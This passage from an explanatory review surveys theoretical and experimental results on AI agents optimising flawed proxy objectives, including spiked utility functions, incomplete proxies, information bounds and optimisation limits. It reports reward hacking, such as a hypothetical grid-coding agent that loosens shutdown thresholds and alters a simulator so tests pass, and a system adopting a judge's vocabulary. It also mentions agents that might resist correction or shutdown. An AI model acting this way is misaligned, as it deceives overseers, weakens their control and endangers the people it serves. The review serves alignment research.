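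A real junction has many more than two switches. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 possible settings, and a test of this kind rules out a catastrophic utility function only if it requires the agent to match people on every setting.

The result is milder when people regard some states as perfect. As long as human utility takes at least three different values, a catastrophic utility function must then give the wrong value to every perfect state and at least one other. If the agent also scored a perfect state at 1, that state would be among its highest-scoring states, and some optimiser might choose it. In a world of 1,000 states, 200 of them perfect, a catastrophic utility function must therefore contain at least 201 errors.

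That protection depends on the demanding definition of catastrophe, so it is weaker than it looks. Suppose the agent scores all 200 perfect states correctly but also gives the worst state a 1. A powerful Boltzmann optimiser that started with all states equally likely would spread its probability evenly over the 201 top-scoring states, and people would hardly notice the mistake. But an optimiser that always picks a single top-scoring state could pick the worst one every time.

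### A spike in a continuous world

Cross and colleagues get a bleaker result for a world that varies continuously. A state is now a point in a cube with n dimensions, which could record the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Utility functions have no sudden jumps, and each must reach both 0 and 1 somewhere. The developers choose a tolerance α and a probability β. An agent passes their test if the chance that its utility differs from the human utility by more than α in a randomly sampled state is below β. However small they make α and β, and whatever people value, some agent with a catastrophic utility function will pass.

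Such an agent's utility function can be the human one with three changes. First, the highest scores are slightly lower and the lowest slightly higher, by no more than half the tolerance, so the change does not affect the test result. Second, a narrow spike rises to 1 at a state that people score at 0. Third, a narrow spike drops to 0 somewhere else, which is needed only because every utility function in the model has to reach 0. Both spikes are so narrow that a random sample lands in one of them with probability below β. The agent scores the tip of the upward spike higher than every other state, so as k grows, nearly all the probability collects around it.

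Perfect states no longer protect people because of the trimming. In the finite model, scoring a perfect state at 0.99 counted as an error. Here the agent can score every perfect state slightly too low and stay within the tolerance, so the spike scores higher than all of them.

Developers could check the worst state. If the agent has to be right about that state, total catastrophe is impossible, but the spike can move to a neighbouring state that is almost as bad.

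"Narrow" is also a little misleading when the world has many dimensions. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a ball of radius 0.25 stretches halfway across the cube along every dimension but fills only about one part in 400,000 of the volume. If 100,000 states are sampled uniformly at random, the chance that none of them falls inside the ball is nearly four in five. A dangerous error can therefore cover a wide range of every variable, and a thorough test can still miss it.

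For a Boltzmann optimizer with utilities between 0 and 1, we can roughly estimate how strong the agent must be before such an error matters, because the optimizer can multiply the probability of any state by at most e^k. Suppose the region of serious disagreement has a probability of one in a million under the base distribution. At k = 5 the agent ends up in that region with probability at most 0.015%, and at k = 10 with probability at most 2.2%. Beyond about k = 14 the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the risk. For each extra unit of k, the developers need a disagreement rate about 2.7 times smaller to keep the same bound.

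When an agent's preferences are wrong about only a few outcomes, divergence and optimisation strength cause the loss together. Agreement about almost every outcome is quite valuable when the agent is weak, but becomes less so as the agent gets stronger. Cross and colleagues see this as a reason to build agents that limit their own optimisation, such as quantilizers, rather than rely only on checks before release.

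### How likely is a catastrophic utility function?

These theorems prove that catastrophic utility functions can pass the tests, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues call their spiked function "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people.

Quantifying the risk would require a probability distribution over the utility functions that training might produce. One candidate gives more probability to simpler functions, since there is some evidence that machine-learning systems favour them. But how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it. "Human values, plus a spike at the worst possible place" ordinarily takes longer to describe than human values alone, which would make it less probable, but in a contrived language it could have the shorter description. According to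 *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, the choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe arbitrarily large or small. A useful estimate would have to start from the biases of a real training method.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a three-state example in which an ordinary misunderstanding is enough to cause a catastrophic error. The states are being at home (worth 0 per step), standing in an airport queue (−1) and being on holiday (11). At each step, someone who tries to leave home has a one in ten chance of reaching the queue. From the queue they can go on holiday, which lasts one step and then returns them home. The best policy is to keep travelling, which earns about 0.83 per step on average.

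A learner tries to infer the rewards from comparisons between states, but the comparisons reflect how good a person's prospects are in each state. The queue rates very highly by that standard because a holiday comes next. If the learner treats prospects as rewards, the function that best fits the data puts the queue 8.3 above home and the holiday 10.2 above home. An agent that maximises this function keeps people in the queue forever, where they get −1 per step, which is worse than staying at home. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because the function already fits them as well as any function can.

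This example shows that an agent can correctly identify the best state and still choose a terrible policy. The learned function ranks the holiday first, just as people do, but the holiday ends after one step, while the agent can make the queue last indefinitely. Because the example has only three invented states, it can't show how often real training goes wrong in this way.

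## An agent that ignores something people value or weighs it differently

The railway agent was wrong about one setting out of four, but a news feed that counts clicks and ignores whether its readers are well informed misjudges every possible selection of articles in the same way. For agents like this, it is more useful to ask which features of the world the agent ignores, and how much of one feature it would give up for another. The share of states it gets wrong is not a useful measure of its divergence.

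### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a state of the world as a list of features, and people want more of each one. Each feature has a minimum value. The features compete for a limited resource, such as money or attention, so beyond some point increasing one means reducing another. People give the agent a proxy that depends on only some of the features, and the agent keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

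One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, and human utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure and wellbeing is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

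Suppose the floors are all zero, and the system starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and wellbeing, a total of 18. If the agent counts only revenue and engagement, and raises them equally while lowering the other two equally, it can pass through the best achievable state, which has 5 of everything and a total of 20. But it keeps going until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, a total of 14.1.

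When the agent reaches the highest possible proxy score, the ignored features are at their floors. If diversity were still above its floor, the agent could reduce it a little without changing the proxy and spend the freed attention on revenue. That would raise the proxy, so the score could not have been the highest possible. The same argument applies to every ignored feature, however much people value it and whatever method the agent uses to search.

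The argument requires every feature to use up some of the shared resource. One anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, complained that assumptions of this kind "are doing a lot of work". The features at risk are those that compete with whatever the agent counts. A recommender system, for example, gains nothing by making its users' gardens uglier, even though its proxy leaves gardens out.

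### When the omission does harm

Reducing a feature to its minimum isn't always bad for people, because the minimum may be quite acceptable or gains in other features may make up for the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore look for a condition that guarantees over-optimisation.

Ignoring the floors for now, their condition is that for any level of human utility, the set of states that the resource limit allows and that people value at that level or higher must be compact. Here, compact means that the set includes its own boundary and doesn't go on forever in any direction. If we change the world far enough in any direction, we must therefore reach a state that the resource limit rules out or that people value below the chosen level.

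Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this compactness condition holds for every level of utility, any incomplete proxy can do unlimited damage. However low the level, optimising the proxy will eventually bring people's utility down to it or below, provided that a feature the proxy omits has a low enough minimum. They also prove the converse, that without compactness there is no such guarantee.

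To see why, take a level of 50. The states that people value at 50 or more form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy score. If an omitted feature's lower limit is low enough, the agent can start from that state, reduce the feature, and use the freed resources to increase a feature it counts. The proxy score is then higher than that of any state worth 50 or more to people, so the new state must be worth less than 50 to them.

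Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a feature as the utility people gain from slightly more of it, divided by the extra resources this takes. Under some technical assumptions, compactness holds if each feature's sensitivity falls towards zero as the feature grows. The agent then keeps increasing things people barely want more of, by giving up things they want badly.

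Neth examines the condition with a smaller example. The world has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), both with a floor of 0. Human utility is x + y, the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. Each further unit of a feature uses twice as much of the resource as the one before, so high values use a lot of it. The best achievable state has about 3.32 of each feature and a utility of 6.64. The agent ends with happiness at 4.25 and beauty at 0, for a utility of 4.25.

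People therefore lose about 2.4 relative to the best achievable state. Relative to the status quo, they lose 1.75 if they start with 3 of each feature, but gain 0.25 if they start with 2 of each.

The table follows the agent from a start of 3 and 3, assuming it uses up any spare resources first and then sacrifices only as much beauty as it needs to.

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | Human utility |
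|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Gaining the last quarter of a unit of happiness requires giving up two units of beauty. An agent that stopped at 4 units of happiness would achieve 94% of the highest possible proxy score and leave people no worse off than when it started. Its preferences would be just as incomplete as those of an agent that maximised the proxy, so the whole loss relative to the status quo comes from pursuing the last 6%.

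Neth's first criticism of compactness is that it is too weak to show that people actually lose. The happiness example satisfies it, yet people who start with 2 of each feature end up better off, because beauty can't fall below 0. If that floor were −1, the agent would end with happiness at about 4.29 and beauty at −1, and the same people would lose 0.71. The theorem guarantees harm only when floors are low enough, and real floors might not be that low.

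Neth also finds the condition too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If no state is worth less than 0, the set of feasible states worth at least 0 includes states with less and less of everything, so it isn't compact. But proxies can clearly do harm even when utility has a lower limit. Neth shows this by passing x + y through an S-shaped curve that squeezes it between 0 and 1. Compactness now fails, but the agent behaves exactly as before, and people who started with 3 of each feature still prefer what they had.

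Neth suggests two conditions in its place:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state that is best for people, at least one omitted feature is above its floor.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its floor today, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its floor is worse than today.

Full optimisation drives the omitted features to their floors, so people end up worse off than in the best achievable state if Minimal Balance holds, and worse off than in the status quo if Actual Balance holds. In the happiness example, Minimal Balance holds wherever people start. Actual Balance fails if they start with 2 of each feature but holds if they start with 3, because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25.

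These conditions come close to assuming their conclusion. Once we know that the agent will eliminate a feature, Actual Balance adds only that eliminating it would be worse than leaving things alone. But the condition replaces a technical one with a question that people can often answer. In Neth's example of a university department that maximises its publication count, the question is whether any number of papers could make up for none of them being significant, and most academics would presumably say no.

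Actual Balance also needs only a ranking of states, so nobody has to put exact numbers on human values, but a ranking can't show how much people lose. On the squeezed scale, the loss from a start of 3 and 3 is about 0.01 out of 1, which might not be worth worrying about. All of these results concern where the process ends and, as Neth acknowledges, not how long it takes to get there.

### Partly sharing the goal

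Economists studied a similar problem long before AI agents existed. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a reason why employers may pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. A bonus for the work that an employer can measure draws effort away from the work that the employer can't measure. A fixed wage gives workers less reason to pursue the measure at the expense of everything else, even though it doesn't improve the measure itself.

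*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this idea to AI. Its agent divides a limited amount of effort among several aspects of quality, and evaluators score only some of them. A fraction λ of the agent's weight on each aspect comes from the evaluators' scores, and the remaining 1 − λ comes from what people really want. At any λ between 0 and 1, people get less than the best achievable result, and the agent tends to put too little effort into the aspects that nobody scores.

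However, giving something too little weight is different from giving it none. Suppose quality has two equally valuable aspects, evaluators score one of them at its true worth, and the value of each aspect is the square root of the effort the agent puts into it. The loss relative to the best achievable result then depends on λ as follows.

| λ | Effort on the unscored aspect | Loss |
|---|---|---|
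| 0.1 | 45% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 23% |
| 1 | 0% | 29% |

An agent that gives equal weight to the scores and its users' real wishes does nearly as well here as a perfect one. The loss also shrinks if the same effort improves both aspects. For example, careful reasoning can make an answer more accurate, which evaluators might check, and more coherent, which they might not.

Wang and Huang expect evaluators to fall behind as agents gain more tools, because tools can go wrong in combination. Ten tools make 45 pairs, while a hundred make 4,950, and few evaluation budgets grow that fast. They argue that a single score for the finished work wouldn't solve this, because one number gives the agent only one dimension of feedback and leaves almost everything else uncontrolled. That doesn't seem to follow, since human utility is also a single number and it depends on everything people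 care about. A score that rises with every aspect of quality doesn't ignore any of them, though it may still weigh them badly.

### Counting everything with the wrong weights

Cross and colleagues study agents of this kind, whose utility functions they call trade-off proxies. Such an agent wants more of every feature that people want more of, but disagrees with them only about how much of one feature is worth giving up for another. For example, if human utility is 2a + b and the agent's is a + 2b, the agent will be too willing to sacrifice a.

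The possible damage depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no feature can increase without another decreasing. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the set of feasible states is bounded, there is a trade-off proxy that will lower people's utility to a given level or below if the agent pursues it hard enough, if and only if the frontier includes a state with utility that low.

In the easy half of the proof, an agent that wants more of everything never settles for a state where it could get more of one thing without giving up any of another, so full optimisation always leads to the frontier. If every state on the frontier is worth more than 50 to people, fully optimising a trade-off proxy cannot leave them with less than 50.

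The other half requires showing that for any point on the frontier, including the one people like least, there is a trade-off proxy that ranks it highest. Suppose an agent compares each state with the chosen point feature by feature and judges it by its largest shortfall. The chosen point has no shortfall, and every other feasible state falls short on at least one feature because the chosen point is on the frontier. The agent therefore likes the chosen point best. This utility function isn't quite a trade-off proxy, because improving a feature other than the worst one doesn't increase utility. The full proof modifies the function slightly so that every improvement does.

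Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. Its objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. It can serve a few excellent meals with expensive ingredients or many poor meals with cheap ones. One possible proxy for the trade-off between them leads the agent to serve as many meals as it can and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

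In Neth's world of happiness and beauty, the frontier is a curve from 4.25 units of beauty and no happiness to 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. People like the two ends of the curve least. The worst trade-off proxy therefore does exactly as much harm as ignoring beauty, but the agent's weights have to be very lopsided to do that much harm. In the table below, people weigh the two features equally and each agent optimises fully.

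| Agent's weights (happiness : beauty) | Happiness | Beauty | Human utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 60 : 40 | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 75 : 25 | 3.91 | 2.32 | 6.23 |
| 90 : 10 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 95 : 5 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

If an agent thinks happiness is three times as important as beauty, people lose only about 6% of the best achievable utility, even when the agent optimises at full strength. The curve of the frontier limits the loss, because each further unit of happiness requires giving up more beauty than the last.

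In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), Armstrong considers an agent that is unsure which of several reward functions is the right one. A small error has a small effect if the frontier between the functions is rounded, but can push the outcome to either end if the frontier is flat.

Suppose friendship and fun share a budget of 10 units, so the frontier is a straight line. An agent that maximises 0.51 × friendship + 0.49 × fun will choose 10 units of friendship and no fun. If people also add the two but with the weights reversed, they would prefer 10 units of fun, but they lose little because the agent's choice gives them a value of 4.9 instead of 5.1. If people instead value friendship multiplied by fun, an even split would give them 25, and the agent's choice gives them 0. The agent's weights are almost right in this case too, and the large loss comes from its treating friendship as a substitute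 for fun.

Armstrong thinks people fear Goodhart's law partly because our real values have diminishing returns, while the reward functions in simple models are often linear. He would build the diminishing returns into what the agent learns. A commenter replied that their exact shape might be hard to infer, and that getting it wrong could bring back a milder form of the same problem.

Sudden jumps like this can also happen when the agent chooses how people spend their time. In the holiday example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the possible long-run divisions of time between home, the airport queue and the holiday form a polygon, and a small change in the rewards can move the agent's choice from one corner to another. Suppose the agent is wrong only about the queue, which is really worth −1. It still keeps people travelling if it scores the queue at 0.9, but leaves them in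 the queue forever if it scores it at 1.1.

The shape of the feasible set also limits how bad a trade-off proxy can be. At the restaurant, serving many poor meals is still better than serving a few poor meals, so even the worst trade-off proxy doesn't lead to the worst possible restaurant. A trade-off proxy could lead to the worst feasible state only if every alternative to that state had more of one feature and less of another, so that it couldn't be compared with any of them. Cross and colleagues show that a rhombus can have such a state, but they regard these shapes as rather unnatural. If a single state has the most of every feature, every trade-off proxy leads there and people lose nothing.

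An agent with a trade-off proxy at least reaches an outcome on the frontier, where nothing can improve without a sacrifice. That guarantee is less valuable than it sounds when features compete. A state with 4.17 units of happiness and 1 of beauty is on the frontier and a state with 3 of each isn't, yet people prefer the second. Even the agent that ignored beauty ended up on the frontier, because it had used up all the resources. The guarantee is more valuable for features that can be preserved without giving up anything else. An agent that ignores such a feature may destroy it by accident, but one that gives it any weight won't destroy it for no reason.

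### Changing the proxy or stopping

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two ways to make an incomplete proxy safer. One is to forbid the agent to change anything the proxy leaves out, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain for people. If beauty has to stay at 3, the agent can raise happiness only to 3.58, and people end up with a utility of 6.58, 99% of the best achievable.

People would have to protect a long list of features, many of which they have never thought of. Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that holding everything constant may not be desirable. For example, if the height of a growing tree isn't in the proxy, the agent will have to keep cutting the tree back.

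Their other proposal is to let people update the proxy at regular intervals. This isn't enough by itself, because an agent might destroy a huge amount of some omitted feature for a trivial gain in the proxy, and the only sure protection against that is to switch the agent off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices no more of an omitted feature than it needs to. They prove that people will keep gaining for a while if the proxy always covers the features with the highest sensitivity and the agent changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the proxy.

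When happiness is at 4 and beauty is at 2, for example, a little extra resource adds four times as much utility if the agent spends it on beauty rather than happiness. People should therefore switch the proxy from happiness to beauty at that point, or preferably sooner. If the proxy always contains the most and least sensitive features, and the agent holds all the others constant, the process eventually reaches the best achievable state.

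Neth doubts that people could do this in practice. They would have to be able to measure every feature, since the proxy might need to include any of them at some point. They would also have to know the sensitivities, which depend on the true utility function. If they knew that function, they could give it to the agent, as the reviewer who raised the tree example also noted. The proof that the process reaches the best state also relies on compactness, which Neth has already rejected as too strong.

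Neth still thinks it is sometimes right to change a proxy that has stopped working. Pursuing several proxies at once can help too, although all of them may miss the same thing.

A less demanding remedy is what Neth calls "chill optimization". People choose the best proxy they can, let the agent pursue it, and stop the agent when things start to get worse. Then they look for a better proxy and try again. They don't need to measure every feature, or even to know how good things are, as long as they can tell whether things are improving. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) propose a related method for agents that learn by trial and error, and prove that it stops training before over-optimisation begins.

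This approach may never reach the best achievable state, and it could fail to improve on the status quo if things get worse from the start. Neth's main worry is that people often can't tell whether things are getting better or worse. The effects of an agent's actions may take time to appear. A natural disaster or somebody else's interference might also make things worse while the agent is doing good, and then stopping it would be a mistake.

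Even a short delay in stopping the agent can cause a large loss, because in the happiness example the damage speeds up as the agent approaches its goal. People who stop it when happiness reaches 4 are back where they started. If they wait until it reaches 4.17, they have lost 0.83, and by 4.25 they have lost 1.75. The agent also has to allow people to switch it off. Neth accepts that it might not, but thinks this problem is probably easier to solve than finding the ideal proxy for every state of the world.

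## An agent given limited information about what people want

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures divergence by how many bits of information the agent's proxy carries about what people want. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe if its proxy carries too little of this information.

The result covers consequentialist objectives that people specify once, in advance. An objective is consequentialist if the reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent reached it. The result doesn't apply to an agent that learns to imitate human actions.

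### Why ignorance can beat skill

In their model, people assign every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The contemporary value is the highest value people can expect from a policy chosen without any information about the world or their wishes, such as the behaviour of an untrained neural network. The primordial value is the highest value they can expect from an agent that knows exactly how the world works but maximises a reward function unrelated to what they want. These are closely related to the baseline value and orthogonal value that the same authors use elsewhere.

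The contemporary value can be much higher. An untrained robot falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but leaves the rest of the world as it was. A superintelligent robot maximising the reward that a random network assigns to camera images would rearrange whatever it could reach to produce the highest-scoring images. There is no reason to expect the result to include anything people care about. Most possible arrangements of the world are worth almost nothing to people, but an agent needs skill to move the world from its current state to one of them.

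Marklund and colleagues also describe a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. If the agent acts at random, it will struggle to write a change that anyone accepts, and the grid will keep running as before. If it is extremely capable and is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests, it can loosen the sensor thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. Outages then become rarer, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. People could forbid this trick once they had thought of it, but Marklund and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the others.

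### How many bits a safe proxy needs

An agent's performance is catastrophic, in their terms, if people's expected reward falls below a threshold t, which lies between the two values. To reach t with an agent that maximises its proxy perfectly, the proxy must satisfy

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × [t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))].

The quantity in square brackets is roughly the information an agent needs to achieve t when an agent with no information would achieve b. Here b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the rewards behind it.

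The other factor, 1/p, depends on how attainable outcomes are. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which any policy could bring it about in each environment, averaged over all the environments the agent might be in. The highest attainability of any outcome is p.

The simplest case shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe, and the outcomes fall at random into a million groups. Only one group will be attainable, and whoever writes the proxy doesn't know which. The agent will pick the outcome that the proxy ranks highest in that group, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome highest in every group. Raising the chance of this from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.3 bits of information per group, or at least 2.3 million bits for a million groups.

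The table gives the minimum information for a threshold of 0.5.

| Attainability (p) | Minimum if b = 0.01 | Minimum if b = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 290 bytes | 710 bytes |
| One in a million | 290 kilobytes | 710 kilobytes |
| One in a billion | 290 megabytes | 710 megabytes |
| One in a trillion | 290 gigabytes | 710 gigabytes |

When p is one in a million, the minimum is about the size of a small photo file. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) puts human feedback at roughly one to two bits per comparison, so people could supply the minimum in one or two million comparisons if none were redundant. When p is one in a trillion and each comparison gives one bit, every person on Earth would have to make nearly 300 comparisons. Whether the minimum is an obstacle depends almost entirely on p, since making b a hundred times smaller multiplies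 the minimum by only 2.4. A proxy that meets the minimum could still be unsafe.

Marklund and colleagues expect p to be tiny. For the coding agent, an outcome is a record of every prompt, log and piece of data it will ever see, and any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrations, not measurements. For the bracket to reach one terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, b would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. That is conceivable, since nearly all random records of that length are gibberish, but the argument then depends heavily on treating every record as a separate outcome.

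### Testing the assumptions

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that people like one outcome reveals nothing about another that differs by a single character in a log file. Human preferences are more regular than that. If a complete description of them fitted into a gigabyte, designers could give the agent a perfect proxy by sending it that gigabyte, however low the attainability. The 290-gigabyte requirement can therefore hold only if human preferences take at least 290 gigabytes to describe.

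A second theorem allows some generalisation by sorting outcomes into known categories. Outcomes in the same category have the same reward, and rewards are independent between categories. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable category. Marklund and colleagues argue that generalisation may not help much, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable in the same environments. If all the outcomes in a category are attainable in exactly the same environments, the category is no more attainable than any one of them.

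At the opposite extreme, suppose a category contains a million outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a million, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one is attainable is then 63%, and the requirement falls from 2.3 million bits to less than four. Real categories must lie between these extremes. "Everyone in the city has electricity tonight" covers a vast number of possible log files, and a competent grid operator can bring about one of them on almost any night, so the theorem's minimum may be no obstacle for broad categories like this.

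The theorems also assume that what is attainable is independent of what people value. This assumption doesn't fit the real world very well, because people have spent centuries making the things they want easier to get, for example by building hospitals and power stations.

Another strong assumption in the theorem is that the agent knows its environment exactly and finds the best policy for its proxy. Developers usually stop training early and then freeze the system, which may not be maximising anything once people start using it. The paper leaves open the question of when such frozen systems are safe.

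People also need to provide less information if they don't have to specify everything in advance. In the simple case with a million groups, they could wait until the agent had discovered which group was attainable, then provide 2.3 bits about that group instead of 2.3 million bits about all the groups. This is a good reason to take seriously the authors' suggestion that agents should keep learning what people want. For example, an agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, or accept feedback as it acts. This wouldn't work if the agent became able to ignore the answers.

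### More information doesn't always mean closer preferences

A proxy that reverses the sign of human utility carries complete information about it, because anyone who knew about the reversal could recover the original. Yet an agent that maximised this proxy would do as much harm as possible. A proxy therefore needs enough bits of information about human utility to be safe, but having them doesn't guarantee that it is.

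In the holiday example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the agent also has all the information it needs but uses it wrongly, and the example doesn't depend on anything as contrived as a reversed sign. The learned function treats people's prospects as rewards, but someone who knew how the three states were connected could work out the true rewards from those prospects, apart from a constant that affects no choice. Partial confusion can also lead the agent to keep people in the airport queue. If the proxy is a weighted average of true rewards and prospects, this happens once prospects have more than about 21% of the weight.

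*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) uses the information available in feedback to limit how well a learner can do on each task. A person's wishes become a judgement, then a visible signal such as a rating, and each stage can carry only a limited amount of information. If a learner must identify which of a million equally likely things someone wants, but the signal carries at most five bits, Cao's bound implies that the learner will be wrong at least 70% of the time. More ratings of other tasks won't help, because they contain no further information about this one. Cao suggests that training beyond this limit teaches a model to fit quirks in the feedback, which could help explain flattery and reward hacking, though the bound doesn't show that this is the cause.

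### Goldilocks' Law

If people can't supply enough information, they can still reduce the agent's optimising power. Marklund and colleagues consider a Boltzmann optimiser that works on policies instead of states and initially gives equal probability to all the best uninformed policies. They write its optimising power as λ instead of k.

Their third theorem, Goldilocks' Law, shows that for any information budget above zero, some proxy within the budget, at some λ above zero, gives people more than the contemporary value. The only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in how good they really are.

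The proof uses a proxy made by multiplying the true reward by a small number, η, and adding random noise. Reducing η can make the proxy's information about the true reward arbitrarily small. But the noise doesn't favour bad policies over good ones, so the first slight increase in λ makes good policies more likely on average. Expected reward initially rises at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the starting policies.

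Suppose two policies look identical in advance, but one is worth 0.6 and the other 0.4. With η at 0.01, the proxy contains less than two millionths of a bit of information about them. People's expected reward starts at 0.5 and initially rises by 0.0001 per unit of λ.

The gain is positive but very small, and the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and λ exist. The proxy people actually have may be very different from the true reward plus unbiased noise. If its errors favour bad policies, even slight optimisation could do harm. The theorem also does not identify the best λ or the point at which further optimisation becomes dangerous.

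In some settings people can find that point by experiment. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study a method that samples several answers from a language model and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Under standard assumptions, they prove that as the number of samples grows, the expected true reward keeps rising, keeps falling, or reverses direction once. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the best number of samples, but it requires both true and proxy scores for a set of answers.

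The stopping rule from *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* doesn't need true scores if people know an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. To be sure of stopping in time, it may stop when further optimisation would still have raised scores on most of the reward functions within that angle, perhaps including the true one.

### The case for a limit on optimisation

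Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell in advance at what point optimising a general-purpose AI becomes dangerous, so developers need a "principled limit" on how hard they optimise it. They start from the claim that a trained model never fully satisfies the objective its developers wrote, because its capacity and training data are limited and the search that produces it is imperfect. That objective is itself only a proxy for what the developers intended.

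Under strong optimisation, much depends on how often very large discrepancies occur. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can measure this frequency because nobody can write the goal down. They consider it plausible that harm is the default, since a discrepancy can grow in any direction that the proxy leaves open. Like Bostrom, they expect capable agents to resist correction, so optimising too far could cause an irreversible loss of control. They recommend stopping training early, with a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity.

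*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives rough guidance on how selective people can safely be when the discrepancy between proxy and goal is independent of the goal. If proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.99 and the discrepancy has a heavy tail, selecting fewer than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive. If the correlation is the same but the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves, selection remains informative down to roughly the top one in 50 billion. Someone who knew only the correlation, and not how the discrepancy was distributed, could not tell which figure applied.

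We can't rule out the harmful case, but that doesn't make it likely. There is a little evidence that real discrepancies have light tails, which counts against the argument. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined the scores that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 passages generated by a language model. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, which has light tails. Kwa et al. also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, then true utility can grow without limit as developers relax the KL penalty. They caution that real errors are probably not independent, and that future reward models may have heavier tails.

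A somewhat lighter tail can also make the goal fall faster, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, where large errors tend to occur when the goal is low.

Heavy tails would also undermine one of the obvious limits on an agent, a cap on its KL divergence from the base policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that if proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, an agent can obtain an enormous average proxy reward while keeping this divergence close to zero, by very rarely producing something with an extremely high score. People could then gain nothing from the optimisation, even under a strict KL limit. Capping the reward would prevent this particular failure.

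According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a flawed objective would lead to loss of control only if the agent cared far too little about disempowering people, or valued something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighed the harm. An argument that every objective is slightly wrong doesn't establish either condition.

Even if developers accept the need for a limit, they can't use this argument to decide where to set it. They can't choose a safety margin without knowing where the dangerous point is. They would also have to decide what to limit, because a small change can be enough to exploit a proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a revised prompt that raised a system's pass rate on an automated check of its reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had adopted the vocabulary that the judge preferred, but its precision at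 identifying defects hadn't improved. A limit on training would not have prevented this, because nobody had retrained the model.

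## Training experiments: a fixed flawed objective pursued harder

In a small enough experiment, researchers can find the point at which further optimisation starts to do harm. They choose a true reward, give the agent a flawed proxy for it, increase the agent's optimisation strength, and record its score on both.

### Larger agents with the same proxy

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine pairs of true and proxy rewards in four simulated environments: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They took optimisation strength to mean the range of policies an agent could search. They raised it mostly by making the agent's neural network 100 to 10,000 times as large. In some environments they also trained the agent for longer, let it control its actions more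 finely, or gave it better observations.

As the networks grew, true reward fell on five of the nine pairs, and on four of those the fall was sudden. In one traffic simulation, cars join a highway from a ramp and the agent drives some of them. The true reward favours short commutes, while the proxy favours a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Cars on the highway far outnumber those on the ramp, so this raised the average speed, but the passengers on the ramp never completed their commutes.

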